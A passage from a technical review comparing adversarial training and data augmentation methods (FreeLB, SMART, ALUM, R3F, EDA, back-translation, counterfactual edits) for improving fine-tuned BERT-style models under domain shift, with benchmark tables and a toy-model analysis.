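On CoLA, holding the mask fixed accounts for about half of FreeLB's gain. The standard deviations range from 0.5 to 1.7 points, so the differences between the last two columns are about as large as the variation between runs.

### Cost and results on GLUE

FreeLB needs $K$ forward and $K$ backward passes per update, so with $K$ at 2 or 3, each update takes two to three times as much computation as vanilla fine-tuning.

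On the GLUE test sets, FreeLB raised BERT-base's overall score from 78.3 to 79.4 and RoBERTa-large's from 88.5 to 88.8. The BERT scores come from single models, but the 88.8 comes from an ensemble of seven models per task, so it is weaker evidence of the method's effect on a single model.

With adversarial training, BERT-base gained most on RTE, from 66.4% to 70.1%, and lost 1.3 points of accuracy on MRPC. On MNLI it gained 1.1 points on genres in the training data and 1.2 on genres outside it, so the method helped about equally with and without this mild domain shift.

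The usual explanation is that training on perturbed embeddings makes the model's output change less when an example is perturbed slightly. To test this, *FreeLB* takes development examples that all the compared models classify correctly and uses 2,000 gradient steps to search for the small perturbation of each that raises the loss most. The table gives the median increase, next to the development scores of the same RoBERTa-large models.

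| Training | CoLA: increase in loss | CoLA: score | MRPC: increase in loss | MRPC: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 0.0006 | 69.9 | 0.0102 | 91.7 |
| PGD | 0.0128 | 70.8 | 0.0057 | 91.2 |
| FreeLB | 0.0001 | 71.4 | 0.0036 | 91.2 |

FreeLB made the models more stable, but the more stable models were not consistently more accurate. On CoLA, the PGD model was about 20 times less stable than the vanilla model and still scored higher. On MRPC, the vanilla model was the least stable and scored highest. The increases are also tiny, even for the vanilla models. Perturbations of this size are unlikely to change the model's prediction on a typical example it already gets right, so the method probably acts mainly on examples near the boundary between two labels.

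### What the worst case costs in the toy model

A perturbation of the two features changes the toy model's score by $w_m\delta_m+w_s\delta_s$. For a given length $\epsilon$, this change is largest when $\delta$ points along the weights, and it then equals $\epsilon$ times the length of the weight vector. The worst-case loss on a training example is

$$\Big(|w_m+w_s-2|+\epsilon\sqrt{w_m^2+w_s^2}\Big)^2$$

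Among the weights that fit the training data, (1, 1) is the shortest vector, with length 1.41 compared with 2 for (0, 2) and (2, 0). Adversarial training therefore favours spreading the weight over both features, as dropout does. For any $\epsilon$ below 1.41, the best weights are exactly (1, 1), whereas dropout shrank them slightly.

The method therefore has the same strengths and weaknesses as dropout when the shortcut disappears or flips. It also makes the model learn less from rare exceptions. With $\epsilon=0.1$ and a shortcut that fails in 1% of the training examples, the best weights are about (1.72, 0.28) instead of (2, 0), and the score on flipped data is $1.43y$ instead of $2y$.

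The result depends on how the method measures the size of a perturbation. Some versions limit each entry of $\delta$ separately (an $\ell_\infty$ limit) instead of its total length (an $\ell_2$ limit). The worst perturbation then changes the score by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is the same for all three models.

| Weights $(w_m,w_s)$ | Worst-case loss with $\epsilon=0.1$, limit on length | Worst-case loss with $\epsilon=0.1$, limit on each entry |
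|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| (1, 1) | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| (2, 0) | 0.04 | 0.04 |

With a limit on each entry, adversarial training does not favour any of these models, and the one it reaches depends on the starting weights. Neither version favours the meaning over the shortcut.

### SMART and ALUM

FreeLB compares the prediction for a perturbed text with the correct label. Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, compare it with the model's own prediction for the original text. If $p(X)$ is the predicted distribution over the labels, the loss is

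$$\mathrm{CE}(p(X),y)+\lambda\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(X)\,\|\,p(X+\delta)\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(p(X+\delta)\,\|\,p(X)\big)\Big]$$

The second term is a smoothness penalty, a consistency loss like R-Drop's but with a worst-case perturbation in place of a second dropout mask. The search for this perturbation has to start from random noise, because at $\delta=0$ the two predictions are identical and the gradient is zero.

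SMART also limits how fast the model changes during training. A second penalty compares the model's current predictions on unperturbed text with those made by a running average of its earlier weights. Jiang and colleagues call this part proximal point optimisation. They removed each part of SMART in turn and measured the development accuracy of BERT-base.

| Method | MNLI | RTE |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 84.5 | 63.5 |
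| SMART | 85.6 | 71.2 |
| SMART without the smoothness penalty | 84.8 | 70.8 |
| SMART without the proximal penalty | 85.4 | 71.2 |

On MNLI, most of the gain disappears without the adversarial smoothness penalty. On RTE, SMART gained 7.7 points, but removing the penalty lowered the score by only 0.4 points, and removing SMART's other component didn't lower it at all. Either component may be enough to stabilise training on such a small dataset, or some other difference from the baseline may explain the gain. The baseline was also weak. When Liang and colleagues tested R-Drop, their vanilla BERT-base scored 68.2% on RTE, only 3 points below SMART.

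Jiang and colleagues point out that SMART raises scores more on MNLI's unfamiliar genres (1.6 points) than on its familiar ones (1.1), and conclude that it reduces the effect of domain shift. But domain shift had hardly any effect on their vanilla model, which scored 84.5% on the familiar genres and 84.4% on the unfamiliar ones.

*Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) introduces ALUM, which keeps the smoothness penalty and drops the proximal one. ALUM is mainly used in pre-training, where BERT learns to fill in hidden words. Several words often fit a gap, so training the model to predict the original word under worst-case noise would penalize reasonable answers. The smoothness penalty applies only when the noise changes the prediction.

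Liu and colleagues pre-trained BERT-base for a million steps, adding the adversarial penalty in the second half. The penalty slows training, so they also trained an ordinary BERT for 1.6 million steps, which took about the same time. They then fine-tuned all the models without the penalty. SQuAD is a set of questions about short passages, and Adversarial SQuAD adds distracting sentences to the passages. Scores on both measure how closely the words of a model's answer match those of the correct answer.

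| Pre-training | SQuAD | Adversarial SQuAD | MNLI, familiar genres | MNLI, new genres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.5 | 54.0 | 84.5 | 84.4 |
| Ordinary, longer | 89.6 | 56.2 | 85.0 | 84.8 |
| ALUM | 90.8 | 60.4 | 85.8 | 86.1 |

Compared with the longer ordinary training, ALUM gained 1.2 points on SQuAD and 4.2 on Adversarial SQuAD. Because the comparison controls for training time, this is evidence that the adversarial penalty improves performance on a challenge set. But the penalty was applied during pre-training, so the result does not show that it would have the same effect in a short fine-tuning run. The ALUM scores in the HiddenCut comparison have the same limitation, because they come from a RoBERTa model with adversarial pre-training and ordinary fine-tuning.

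One of ALUM's larger gains, on ANLI, is doubtful. ANLI is an inference dataset built to be difficult for existing models. Liu and colleagues report that RoBERTa-large scores 57.0% on its test set with ALUM and 49.7% without it. Jiang and colleagues report 53.7% for the same baseline, which would reduce the gain from 7.3 points to 3.3. The training data in this comparison also included ANLI, so the test was not out-of-distribution.

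### Is random noise enough?

Adversarial training takes a lot of compute because it searches for a worst-case direction. *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* (Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2020) introduces R3F, a method that skips this search. R3F uses SMART's smoothness penalty but draws the perturbation at random from a normal or uniform distribution.

For a linear model with squared loss, random noise differs from worst-case noise mainly in strength. In the toy model, independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$ on each feature adds an average penalty of $\sigma^2(w_m^2+w_s^2)$ to the loss. This penalty again favours (1, 1), and with $\sigma=1/3$ it equals the penalty from dropout at a rate of 0.1.

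But a random perturbation can be much weaker than the worst one of the same length. In $d$ dimensions, it typically changes a linear score by only $1/\sqrt d$ as much, which is about 1/88 for ten tokens in BERT-base. Larger random noise can make up for this. In a deep network, unlike a linear model, the most sensitive direction can change from one example to the next. A search can find that direction, whereas random noise is spread equally over all directions.

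Aghajanyan and colleagues set the scale of R3F's noise to $10^{-5}$ per entry, the same as SMART's limit. R3F should therefore have had much less effect than SMART if the worst-case direction were essential. The table compares median development scores for RoBERTa-large from separate papers. The first two rows come from ten runs each and the last from five.

| Method | MNLI | RTE | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
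| Vanilla, with longer training | 90.8 | 87.4 | 68.4 |
| R3F | 91.1 | 88.4 | 70.6 |
| FreeLB | 90.6 | 88.1 | 71.1 |

R3F and FreeLB are within about half a point of each other on all three tasks. Aghajanyan and colleagues' main comparison makes R3F look slightly better because it compares the best of ten R3F runs with FreeLB's medians. R3F did not help on SST-2, where its median was 96.2%, below the 96.9% of the longer vanilla training.

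Aghajanyan and colleagues count R3F as adding one forward pass, which increases the computation in a training step by about a third. By the same count, SMART and FreeLB double the computation even with a single search step. R3F's advantage is smaller in practice if its backward pass has to cover both the original input and the noisy copy.

They also tested R3F under a shift of language, by fine-tuning XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, on English inference data and evaluating it in fifteen languages. Averaged over five runs, R3F raised accuracy by 0.3 points in English and by about 0.4 on average in the other fourteen languages, although it lowered accuracy in Swahili by 1.3. The average gain under shift was about the same as the gain in English.

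Another experiment bears on the theory that fine-tuning distorts pre-trained features. Aghajanyan and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on SST-2, froze it, and trained a linear classifier on its features for each of six other GLUE tasks. On all six, vanilla fine-tuning gave the worst results, and the best came from R3F or a variant that also limits how much the classifier head's output can change when its input changes, ahead of SMART. Random noise (R3F) therefore seems to preserve general features at least as well as worst-case noise (SMART).

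FreeLB's updates are also partly random, so the published gains give little reason to think that the worst-case direction is essential for accuracy. But most of the evidence comes from in-distribution tests, and none of these papers compares random and worst-case noise on a challenge set such as HANS.

### A bound on out-of-distribution error

*Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training* (Yi, Hou and colleagues, 2021) gives a theoretical reason to expect better results on shifted data. It measures the shift with a Wasserstein distance, which is based on how far examples must move to turn one distribution into another. In the version used here, the shifted distribution $Q$ is within distance $r$ of the training distribution $P$ if their examples can be paired so that the two examples in each pair differ by at most $r$ in every entry. All such distributions form a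 Wasserstein ball around $P$.

The highest risk on any distribution in the ball equals the average worst-case loss when every example from $P$ may move by up to $r$ in each entry, which is the objective of adversarial training. A model that has low loss under these perturbations therefore does well on every distribution in the ball.

The theorem has to allow for the fact that training uses $n$ examples and not the whole distribution. Let $\kappa$ be the largest change in loss that a perturbation of up to $2r$ per entry can cause, averaged over the training examples. With probability at least $1-\theta$, every $Q$ in the ball satisfies

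$$R_Q(f)-\hat R(f)\;\le\;\kappa+M\sqrt{\frac{(2d_0)^{2D/r^2+1}\ln 2+2\ln(1/\theta)}{n}}$$

Here $M$ is the largest possible loss, $d_0$ is the number of entries in an input, and $D$ is the greatest distance between two inputs, measured as the sum of the absolute differences of their entries. The left side combines ordinary overfitting with the ID–OOD gap. Adversarial training is meant to reduce the first term on the right. The second is the sampling term, which shrinks as the training set grows.

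For language models, the sampling term is far too large for the bound to be useful. An input of 128 tokens in BERT-base has $d_0=128\times768=98{,}304$ entries. MNLI has 392,702 training examples. If the exponent is 3, the term is

$$M\sqrt{\frac{196{,}608^3\times0.693}{392{,}702}}\approx116{,}000\,M$$

The theorem then guarantees only that the error is below about 116,000 times the largest possible loss, which is true of any model.

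An exponent of 3 is also far too low, because it requires $D=r^2$. In their BERT experiments with a limit on each entry, Yi and colleagues allowed perturbations of 0.001, which corresponds to $r=0.0005$. All possible inputs would have to lie within a total distance of 0.00000025 of one another. Even if the exponent fell to 1, the lowest value it can approach, the sampling term would still be $0.59M$. The bound does not grow with the number of weights, but at this scale it neither supports nor rules out a benefit from adversarial training.

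Yi and colleagues exclude distant shifts because a larger $r$ makes the bound uninformative. Their example is a model trained on photographs and tested on cartoons, where most pixels differ. Replacing film reviews with reviews of other products changes many tokens, so it is probably a distant shift too.

A larger ball would not solve the problem. In the toy model, flipping the shortcut from +1 to −1 moves the input a distance of 2. A ball large enough to include this flip also includes flipping the meaning, which would make the label wrong. Once $\epsilon$ exceeds 1.41, the weights with the lowest worst-case loss are (0, 0), so the model ignores its input. Adversarial training can make a model insensitive to small changes in every direction, but it cannot distinguish large changes that should preserve the label from those that should change it.

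### BERT under domain shift

The experiments are more informative than the bound. Yi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on one source of text and tested it on another. For MNLI, they trained on transcribed telephone conversations. In the other task, the model rated how similar two sentences are, and the training and test sentences came from different collections of captions or news. Scores on this task are correlations multiplied by 100. The table shows results for perturbations of limited length.

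| Training data → shifted test data | ID: vanilla | ID: adversarial | OOD: vanilla | OOD: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 → IMDb | 93.57 | 93.57 | 90.06 | 91.50 |
| IMDb → SST-2 | 94.36 | 94.88 | 87.00 | 88.53 |
| Telephone → face-to-face conversations | 83.01 | 83.16 | 81.56 | 83.59 |
| Telephone → letters | 83.01 | 83.16 | 82.45 | 83.76 |
| Images → MSRvid (captions) | 98.38 | 97.81 | 89.52 | 90.61 |
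| MSRvid → Images (captions) | 98.55 | 97.45 | 84.12 | 83.63 |
| Headlines → MSRpar (news) | 97.59 | 96.73 | 62.07 | 64.48 |
| MSRpar → Headlines (news) | 97.55 | 97.33 | 75.58 | 75.27 |

Adversarial training improved six of the eight out-of-distribution scores, and seven with a limit on each entry instead. The sentiment and MNLI results are the most encouraging, because accuracy on shifted data rose by 1.3 to 2.0 points while in-distribution accuracy rose by at most 0.5. Better in-distribution accuracy alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gains. But the sentiment shift is mild, since SST-2 and IMDb both contain film reviews. Yi and colleagues do not report how much results vary between seeds, which makes differences of one or two points hard to judge.

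Yi and colleagues treat smaller gaps between ID and OOD scores as support for their claim, but in one of the caption results the gap narrowed while both scores fell. For the model trained on MSRvid, adversarial training lowered the MSRvid score more than the Images score, so the gap went from 14.4 to 13.8 points.

In their image experiments, adversarial training helped most when the shift resembled the perturbations used in training. Training an image classifier this way, with a limit on the length of the perturbation, raised its average accuracy on corrupted pictures from 57.8% to 71.0% and its accuracy on pictures with random noise from 34.8% to 70.4%. But accuracy fell from 67.0% to 51.1% on pictures with added fog and from 36.8% to 19.5% on pictures with altered contrast. Yi and colleagues suggest that fog and altered contrast shrink the pixel values, so a perturbation of the usual size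 becomes too large in comparison.

### Changing words instead of embeddings

A model can also train on real altered texts, though finding them takes work. Altinisik and colleagues compared the two approaches on sentiment analysis. They fine-tuned BERT on film reviews from IMDb or from MR, a set of shorter reviews, and tested it on Yelp reviews, which come from another domain.

Two of their methods perturb embeddings. One trains on the correct labels under projected-gradient noise, as FreeLB does, and the other uses a smoothness penalty like SMART's. Three others replace words during training. For example, A2T finds the word with the largest gradient and substitutes a synonym. The last column of the table gives the average success rate of four word-replacement attacks on models trained on IMDb, so lower numbers are better.

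| Method | IMDb → Yelp | MR → Yelp | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 91.2 | 87.1 | 63.8 |
| Embeddings, correct labels | 92.1 | 88.2 | 66.2 |
| Embeddings, smoothness penalty | 92.1 | 81.8 | 71.4 |
| Words, A2T | 90.0 | 83.6 | 59.5 |
| Words, A2T with a language model | 89.2 | 81.8 | 49.2 |
| Words, BERT-Attack | 90.0 | 80.4 | 52.6 |

Perturbing the embeddings with the correct labels raised accuracy on Yelp by about one point in both cases, in line with Yi and colleagues' results for mild shifts. All three word-replacement methods lowered it by 1.2 to 6.7 points. Altinisik and colleagues suggest that the replacements sometimes change a review's meaning but not its label. Span deletion could also change the meaning in this way.

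The smoothness penalty gave inconsistent results. It helped on Yelp after training on IMDb but lowered accuracy by more than five points after training on MR, even though it raised accuracy on MR itself from 85.3% to 86.5%. A developer who chose the method by its in-distribution score would have missed the drop. Each setting has only one figure, so a single bad run could be responsible.

The ranking of the methods reverses when the models are attacked. Training on replaced words protected the IMDb models, while perturbing embeddings made them somewhat easier to attack on average. This is further evidence that small perturbations of the embeddings do not prepare a model for real changes of wording, even though they can produce vectors that no edit to the text can.

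The word-replacement methods were also much slower to train. On IMDb, they took around 25 hours, compared with about 160 minutes for the embedding methods and 79 minutes for vanilla fine-tuning.

The weakness persists in larger models. Work from 2026 finds that adversarially trained chat models still fail on simple rewordings because their training covers too little of the data distribution.

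## Rule-based augmentation: rewriting the training examples

Rule-based augmentation uses a rule to rewrite each training example, such as by replacing a word with a synonym, and adds the copy to the training set with either its old label or a new one that the rule prescribes. This exposes the model to changes of wording, which noise in the embeddings does little to prepare it for. Unlike the word-replacement attacks that Altinisik and colleagues used in training, the rule doesn't search for the edit that raises the loss most, so it can run once before training starts.

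*Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training* (2019) describes the aim of data augmentation as creating new, realistic-looking examples without changing their labels. To improve performance on shifted data, the copies must have correct labels, and the changes must also make a shortcut less reliable for predicting the label. The toy model with a meaning feature and a shortcut shows why both conditions matter. The table lists the weights $(w_m,w_s)$ that fit the original examples and the copies exactly.

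| What the rule changes | Label of the copy | Weights that fit exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | kept | any that add up to 2 |
| The shortcut, set at random | kept | (2, 0) |
| The meaning, flipped | flipped | (2, 0) |
| The meaning, flipped | kept | (0, 2) |

If every example gets one copy with a randomised shortcut, half of the copies contradict the shortcut, so exceptions make up a quarter of the enlarged training set. Training then corrects the difference between the weights 3 times as slowly as their sum, compared with 99 times as slowly when 1% of the examples are exceptions. Dropout and adversarial training pull the weights towards (1, 1), whereas this rule leaves the meaning as the only thing the model can rely on.

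The last row shows the damage a wrong label can do. If the rule reverses the meaning but keeps the old label, a model can fit the training examples exactly only by ignoring their meaning.

### Four random edits

Wei and Zou (2019), in *EDA*, proposed a set of simple edits that work on any text. EDA, short for "easy data augmentation", makes each copy with one of four operations, chosen at random:

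1. Synonym replacement swaps $n$ random words for synonyms from a dictionary, leaving out very common words such as "the".
2. Random insertion puts a synonym of a random word at a random position, $n$ times.
3. Random swap exchanges the positions of two random words, $n$ times.
4. Random deletion removes each word with probability $\alpha$.

A sentence of $l$ words gets $n=\alpha l$ replacements, insertions or swaps, so a ten-word sentence gets one such edit when $\alpha=0.1$. The edited copy always keeps the original label.

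The table shows illustrative edits made by each operation to a negative review and an inference pair. The pair's premise, "The lawyer thanked the actor after the trial", entails its hypothesis, "The lawyer thanked the actor". EDA edits the hypothesis.

| Operation | "There is no reason at all to watch this film" | "The lawyer thanked the actor" |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym replacement | "… to watch this movie": still negative | "The lawyer thanked the player": **no longer entailed** |
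| Random insertion | "There is no reason movie at all …": still negative | "The lawyer attorney thanked the actor": still entailed |
| Random swap | "There is no film at all to watch this reason": garbled, still negative | "The actor thanked the lawyer": **no longer entailed** |
| Random deletion | "There is reason at all to watch this film": **now positive** | "Lawyer thanked the actor": still entailed |

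Such errors are rare for any one sentence. EDA picks deletion for a quarter of the copies, and deletion removes "no" a tenth of the time, so about one copy in forty loses its negation this way. The swap that reverses the hypothesis is equally rare, because it is one of ten possible word pairs. But the swapped copy is particularly harmful because it is still labelled "entailment" after its meaning has changed, and all its words still appear in the premise. It therefore trains the model to rely on word overlap, as in the last row of the first table.

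Editing a word can change the label more easily in natural language inference than in sentiment analysis. An inference label depends on how two sentences relate, and a single noun can determine that relation. A long review usually repeats its opinion, so its label can stay the same when a word is removed.

To check whether EDA preserves labels, Wei and Zou trained a network on product pros and cons, then compared its internal vectors for original and edited test sentences. The vectors were close, and Wei and Zou concluded that EDA had preserved most labels. This is weak evidence, because a network insensitive to the word "no" would also produce similar vectors for a sentence with and without it.

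Wei and Zou tested EDA on five classification tasks with two older kinds of network that lacked BERT's kind of pre-training. Average accuracy rose from 76.9% to 79.9% with 500 training examples, and from 87.8% to 88.6% with the full datasets. They expected little benefit for models such as BERT.

### Back-translation and the consistency loss

Back-translation rewrites a whole sentence by translating it into another language and back. "There is no reason at all to watch this film" might become "There is absolutely no reason to see this movie". The result is usually grammatical, but the method needs two translation models, and any translation errors carry over into the new examples.

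Training can use the copies with their original labels, or it can apply a consistency loss. If $D$ is the labelled data, $U$ a collection of unlabelled texts and $\tilde x$ a rewritten copy of $x$, the total loss is

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\mathrm{CE}\big(p(x),y\big)+\frac{\lambda}{|U|}\sum_{x\in U}\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(\tilde x)\big)\Big]$$

The second term is the consistency loss, with strength $\lambda$. This loss needs no labels, so $U$ can be far larger than $D$. *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020) gives realism as one reason for using back-translation here. When the copy is realistic, it is safer to require the same prediction for it as for the original. *CERM* (2024), a system that searches scientific literature for undiscovered connections, uses EDA in the same loss because EDA takes less computation than back-translation.

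The fluency of the copies may matter less than this argument implies. *Unsupervised Data Augmentation with Naive Augmentation and without Unlabeled Data* (2020) compares back-translation with random word replacement, both under a consistency loss. On film, restaurant and product reviews, random replacement did as well or better. On a task about scientific evidence, back-translation scored 7.5 points below ordinary supervised training, probably because the translation models had not been trained on scientific text. Much of the benefit came from the unlabelled data. Applying the loss only to the labelled examples gave 20% to 48% of the possible gain on the reviews.

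Even with the consistency loss, the translation must keep the original's label. Dropping "no" can change the correct label, but the loss still pushes the model's predictions for the two versions together. The loss also does not stop the model from relying on a shortcut that remains in the translation.

### Why pre-training leaves less to gain

Longpre, Wang and DuBois (2020), in *How Effective is Task-Agnostic Data Augmentation for Pretrained Transformers?*, tested whether EDA and back-translation still help after pre-training. They used three pre-trained transformers, BERT-base, RoBERTa-base and XLNet-base, on six datasets, including SST-2 and MNLI, cut down to between 500 and about 8,700 training examples.

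They improved both methods slightly. Their EDA replaces a word only with a synonym of the same part of speech, so "back" in "to back the government" cannot become "rear". Their back-translation translates the text into German, produces six English versions from that and keeps the one that differs most from the original.

For each model, dataset and training size, they tried 30 combinations of settings with three seeds each. They then reran the best combination with 20 seeds and averaged the test accuracy of the ten runs that did best on validation data. The table shows the average gain in points from the better of the two methods. The first two rows are Wei and Zou's results for EDA alone, on a partly different group of datasets.

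| Model | 500 examples | 2,000 examples | Full training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, no pre-training | +3.8 | +0.7 | +0.9 |
| Convolutional network, no pre-training | +2.1 | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| BERT-base | +1.13 | +0.82 | +0.61 |
| XLNet-base | +0.56 | +0.22 | −0.01 |
| RoBERTa-base | −0.14 | +0.02 | +0.03 |

The comparison is biased towards augmentation, because twice as many settings were tried for the two augmentation methods combined as for the single baseline. Even so, augmentation barely improved RoBERTa's performance.

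BERT's gains came largely from MNLI. With 1,000 examples, back-translation raised BERT's accuracy there from 54.2% to 58.2%. RoBERTa scored 73.2% on the same task without augmentation and 72.0% with back-translation. Switching to a better pre-trained model therefore raised accuracy far more than rewriting the data did.

Longpre and colleagues suggest that pre-training already provides the variety that these edits are meant to add. The training data for a network without pre-training may contain "wishy-washy" once or never, so the network can learn from a copy that uses a different word. RoBERTa's pre-training text contains many such words in many contexts. To check this explanation, they collected film reviews that an LSTM classified correctly only with augmentation but RoBERTa classified correctly without it. A hundred of these reviews contained 206 words found in no other review, compared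 with an average of 116 for a hundred random ones.

The explanation also fits the toy model. If a model already treats "film" and "movie" alike, a copy of an example that swaps one for the other changes neither the meaning feature nor the shortcut, so it adds no constraint. But XLNet and RoBERTa differ from BERT in more than the amount of pre-training, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these differences.

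All of these tests are in-distribution. Longpre and colleagues thought augmentation might still help on shifted data if the target domain was rare in the pre-training text.

### EDA on shifted data

Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized but not Robust?*, tested EDA on shifted data. They doubled the size of SNLI, a dataset built from image captions, by adding edited copies of its examples, and fine-tuned RoBERTa on the result. They then measured accuracy on ten groups of harder inference items, three of which come from HANS.

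| Training data | SNLI | Average of ten shifted groups |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 89.6 | 61.74 |
| SNLI with EDA | 87.2 | 63.14 |
| SNLI with MNLI | 87.8 | 63.30 |
| Hardest 10% of SNLI | 62.6 | 65.75 |

EDA lowered in-distribution accuracy by 2.4 points and raised the shifted average by 1.4. Nearly all of that gain came from HANS, where the three scores rose by 4.4 to 4.7 points. The gains and losses on the other seven groups almost cancelled out.

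The HANS gain is hard to attribute to EDA's edits. Random edits with unchanged labels should not make a model rely less on word overlap, and keeping only a tenth of the data raised the HANS scores much more. Two of the baseline HANS scores were below 30%, whereas a model that always predicted "entailment" would score 50% on a balanced set. The scores therefore probably cover only items where the premise does not entail the hypothesis. A model would improve on those items just by predicting "entailment" less often, even if it got no better at recognizing entailment.

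The results for question answering were less favourable. BERT trained on Google search questions averaged 32.91% on six other question-answering datasets. Adding edited copies of the questions lowered this to 32.35%, while adding five real datasets raised it to 42.69%.

Gokhale and colleagues also tested models on altered SNLI text. EDA raised accuracy from 77.0% to 80.2% on text with words replaced by dictionary synonyms, which is similar to the changes EDA makes in training. It lowered accuracy from 81.3% to 77.7% on text with swapped characters, which resemble typing errors.

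### Swapping subject and object

A rule aimed at a known shortcut can achieve more with far fewer examples. In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) swapped the subjects and objects of hypotheses from MNLI. Their best method discards the original premise and pairs each hypothesis with its swapped version. For example, "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" becomes the premise for "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", with the new label "neutral".

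This rule makes the same edit as EDA's harmful swap but assigns the opposite label. That label is wrong for verbs like "met", since "The buyer met the seller" entails "The seller met the buyer", but such verbs are uncommon.

Min and colleagues added 101, 405 or 1,215 of these pairs to MNLI and fine-tuned BERT-base 15 times for each size. Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%. On HANS items where the words overlap but the premise does not entail the hypothesis, average accuracy rose from 28% to 71% with 405 pairs (about 0.1% of the training set) and to 73% with 1,215.

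The augmentation also lowered accuracy from 96% to 77% on overlap items where the premise does entail the hypothesis. Average accuracy across the two kinds of overlap item therefore rose by 13 points, from 62% to 75%, compared with a 45-point gain on the non-entailed items alone. Across all of HANS, accuracy rose only from 57% to 62%.

The rule did carry over to constructions that it never produced. The table shows accuracy without augmentation and with 1,215 pairs.

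| Construction | Not entailed | Entailed | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase ("The judge behind the manager saw the doctors") | 41% → 89% | 100% → 86% | 70.5% → 87.5% |
| Relative clause ("The actors called the banker who the tourists saw") | 33% → 83% | 99% → 89% | 66% → 86% |
| Conjunction ("The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists") | 45% → 81% | 83% → 66% | 64% → 73.5% |
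| Passive ("The senators were helped by the managers") | 1% → 13% | 100% → 67% | 50.5% → 40% |

The model clearly became better at telling entailed from non-entailed items with prepositional phrases and relative clauses. For passives, the main change was that it answered "entailment" less often, and its average accuracy across entailed and non-entailed items fell below chance. On the other two types of HANS item, whose hypotheses are copied whole from the premise, this average rose by 2 points or less.

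Min and colleagues distinguish two reasons why BERT might fail on HANS. BERT may not have learned the relevant grammar in pre-training, or it may have learned the grammar but seen too few examples in MNLI to learn that the task requires it. The quick improvement on relative clauses supports the second explanation, because the 1,215 simple sentences contain no relative clauses and so could hardly have taught BERT that construction. The first explanation may account for the failure on passives.

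As a control, they shuffled the words of both sentences and gave the pair a random label. This brought no improvement, so noise in the word order is not enough. But someone has to know the shortcut in advance to write a targeted rule. Chen and colleagues add that working out the new labels takes careful design, which makes such rules hard to transfer to other tasks.

### Counterfactual edits by people

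People can change a text's meaning without a fixed rule. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to edit film reviews so that positive ones became negative and vice versa. The workers had to keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. One turned "one of the worst ever scenes" into "one of the wildest ever scenes" and changed the rating from 3 stars to 8. Researchers call such data counterfactually augmented.

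In the toy model, these edits flip both the meaning and the label but leave the shortcut unchanged. If each original has one edited copy, the shortcut is right exactly half the time, so it no longer helps predict the label. Kaushik and colleagues saw the same effect in a simple word-based classifier. When trained on the original reviews, it treated "romantic" as a sign of a positive review and "horror" as a sign of a negative one. The workers had no reason to edit such words, so in the combined data the words appeared with both labels and lost their influence on the classifier's predictions.

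Kaushik and colleagues compared training sets of equal size, to separate the effect of the edits from the effect of more data. The table shows the accuracy of BERT-base.

| Test data | 3,400 original reviews | 1,700 originals and 1,700 edited copies |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | 90.2 | 88.5 |
| Amazon product reviews | 80.0 | 85.1 |
| Twitter posts | 79.3 | 82.9 |
| Yelp reviews | 85.3 | 89.4 |

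Accuracy rose by 3.6 to 5.1 points on the three shifted datasets but fell by 1.7 on the original one, so better in-distribution accuracy cannot explain the gains. The figures include no measure of variation between runs, but accuracy improved on all three shifted datasets.

The edits were expensive compared with typical augmentation. Workers spent about five minutes on each review and earned 65 cents per revision. The whole project, including a similar set of inference pairs, cost $10,778.

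### Negative results on inference

The benefit did not carry over to natural language inference. Kaushik and colleagues had workers rewrite the premises and hypotheses of about 1,700 SNLI pairs to fit the other two labels, which gave about 8,300 pairs in total. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-base separately on this set and on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, then tested both models on MNLI.

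Training on the edited set worked better than training on its 1,700 original pairs alone, but no better than training on the ordinary set of equal size. Huang and colleagues point out that minimal edits repeat most of the original text. The edited set contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set. If an edit takes a worker as long as a new example, as they assume, there is little reason to pay for the edit.

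Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found that the effect of edited data depends on the model. On MNLI, BERT scored 60.2% with edited data and 59.7% with an equal amount of plain data, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. RoBERTa scored 70.0% with edited data and 73.8% with plain data. As with EDA, the model with more pre-training benefited less. Edited data helped only when there were fewer than about 2,000 examples.

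### Edits that cover only part of the meaning

Joshi and He trace the problem to edits that change only some of the features that matter. Suppose a premise mentions two children eating pizza. A worker can make the hypothesis "The two children are eating" false by changing "eating" to "drinking" or by changing "two" to "three". If all workers change the verb, the number of children appears with both labels, so the training data makes it look as uninformative as a shortcut.

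Adding a third weight to the toy model shows the effect. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be two meaning features, such as the verb and the number, and let $s$ be the shortcut. All three equal the label $y$ in the original data. Starting from zero weights, plain training gives each feature a weight of 2/3. If we add copies in which $m_1$ and the label flip while $m_2$ and $s$ stay the same, training instead gives $m_1$ a weight of 2 and both $m_2$ and $s$ a weight of 0.

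| Shifted data | Score after plain training | Score with edits to $m_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut flips | $0.67y$ | $2y$ |
| Shortcut and $m_1$ both disappear | $0.67y$ | 0 |

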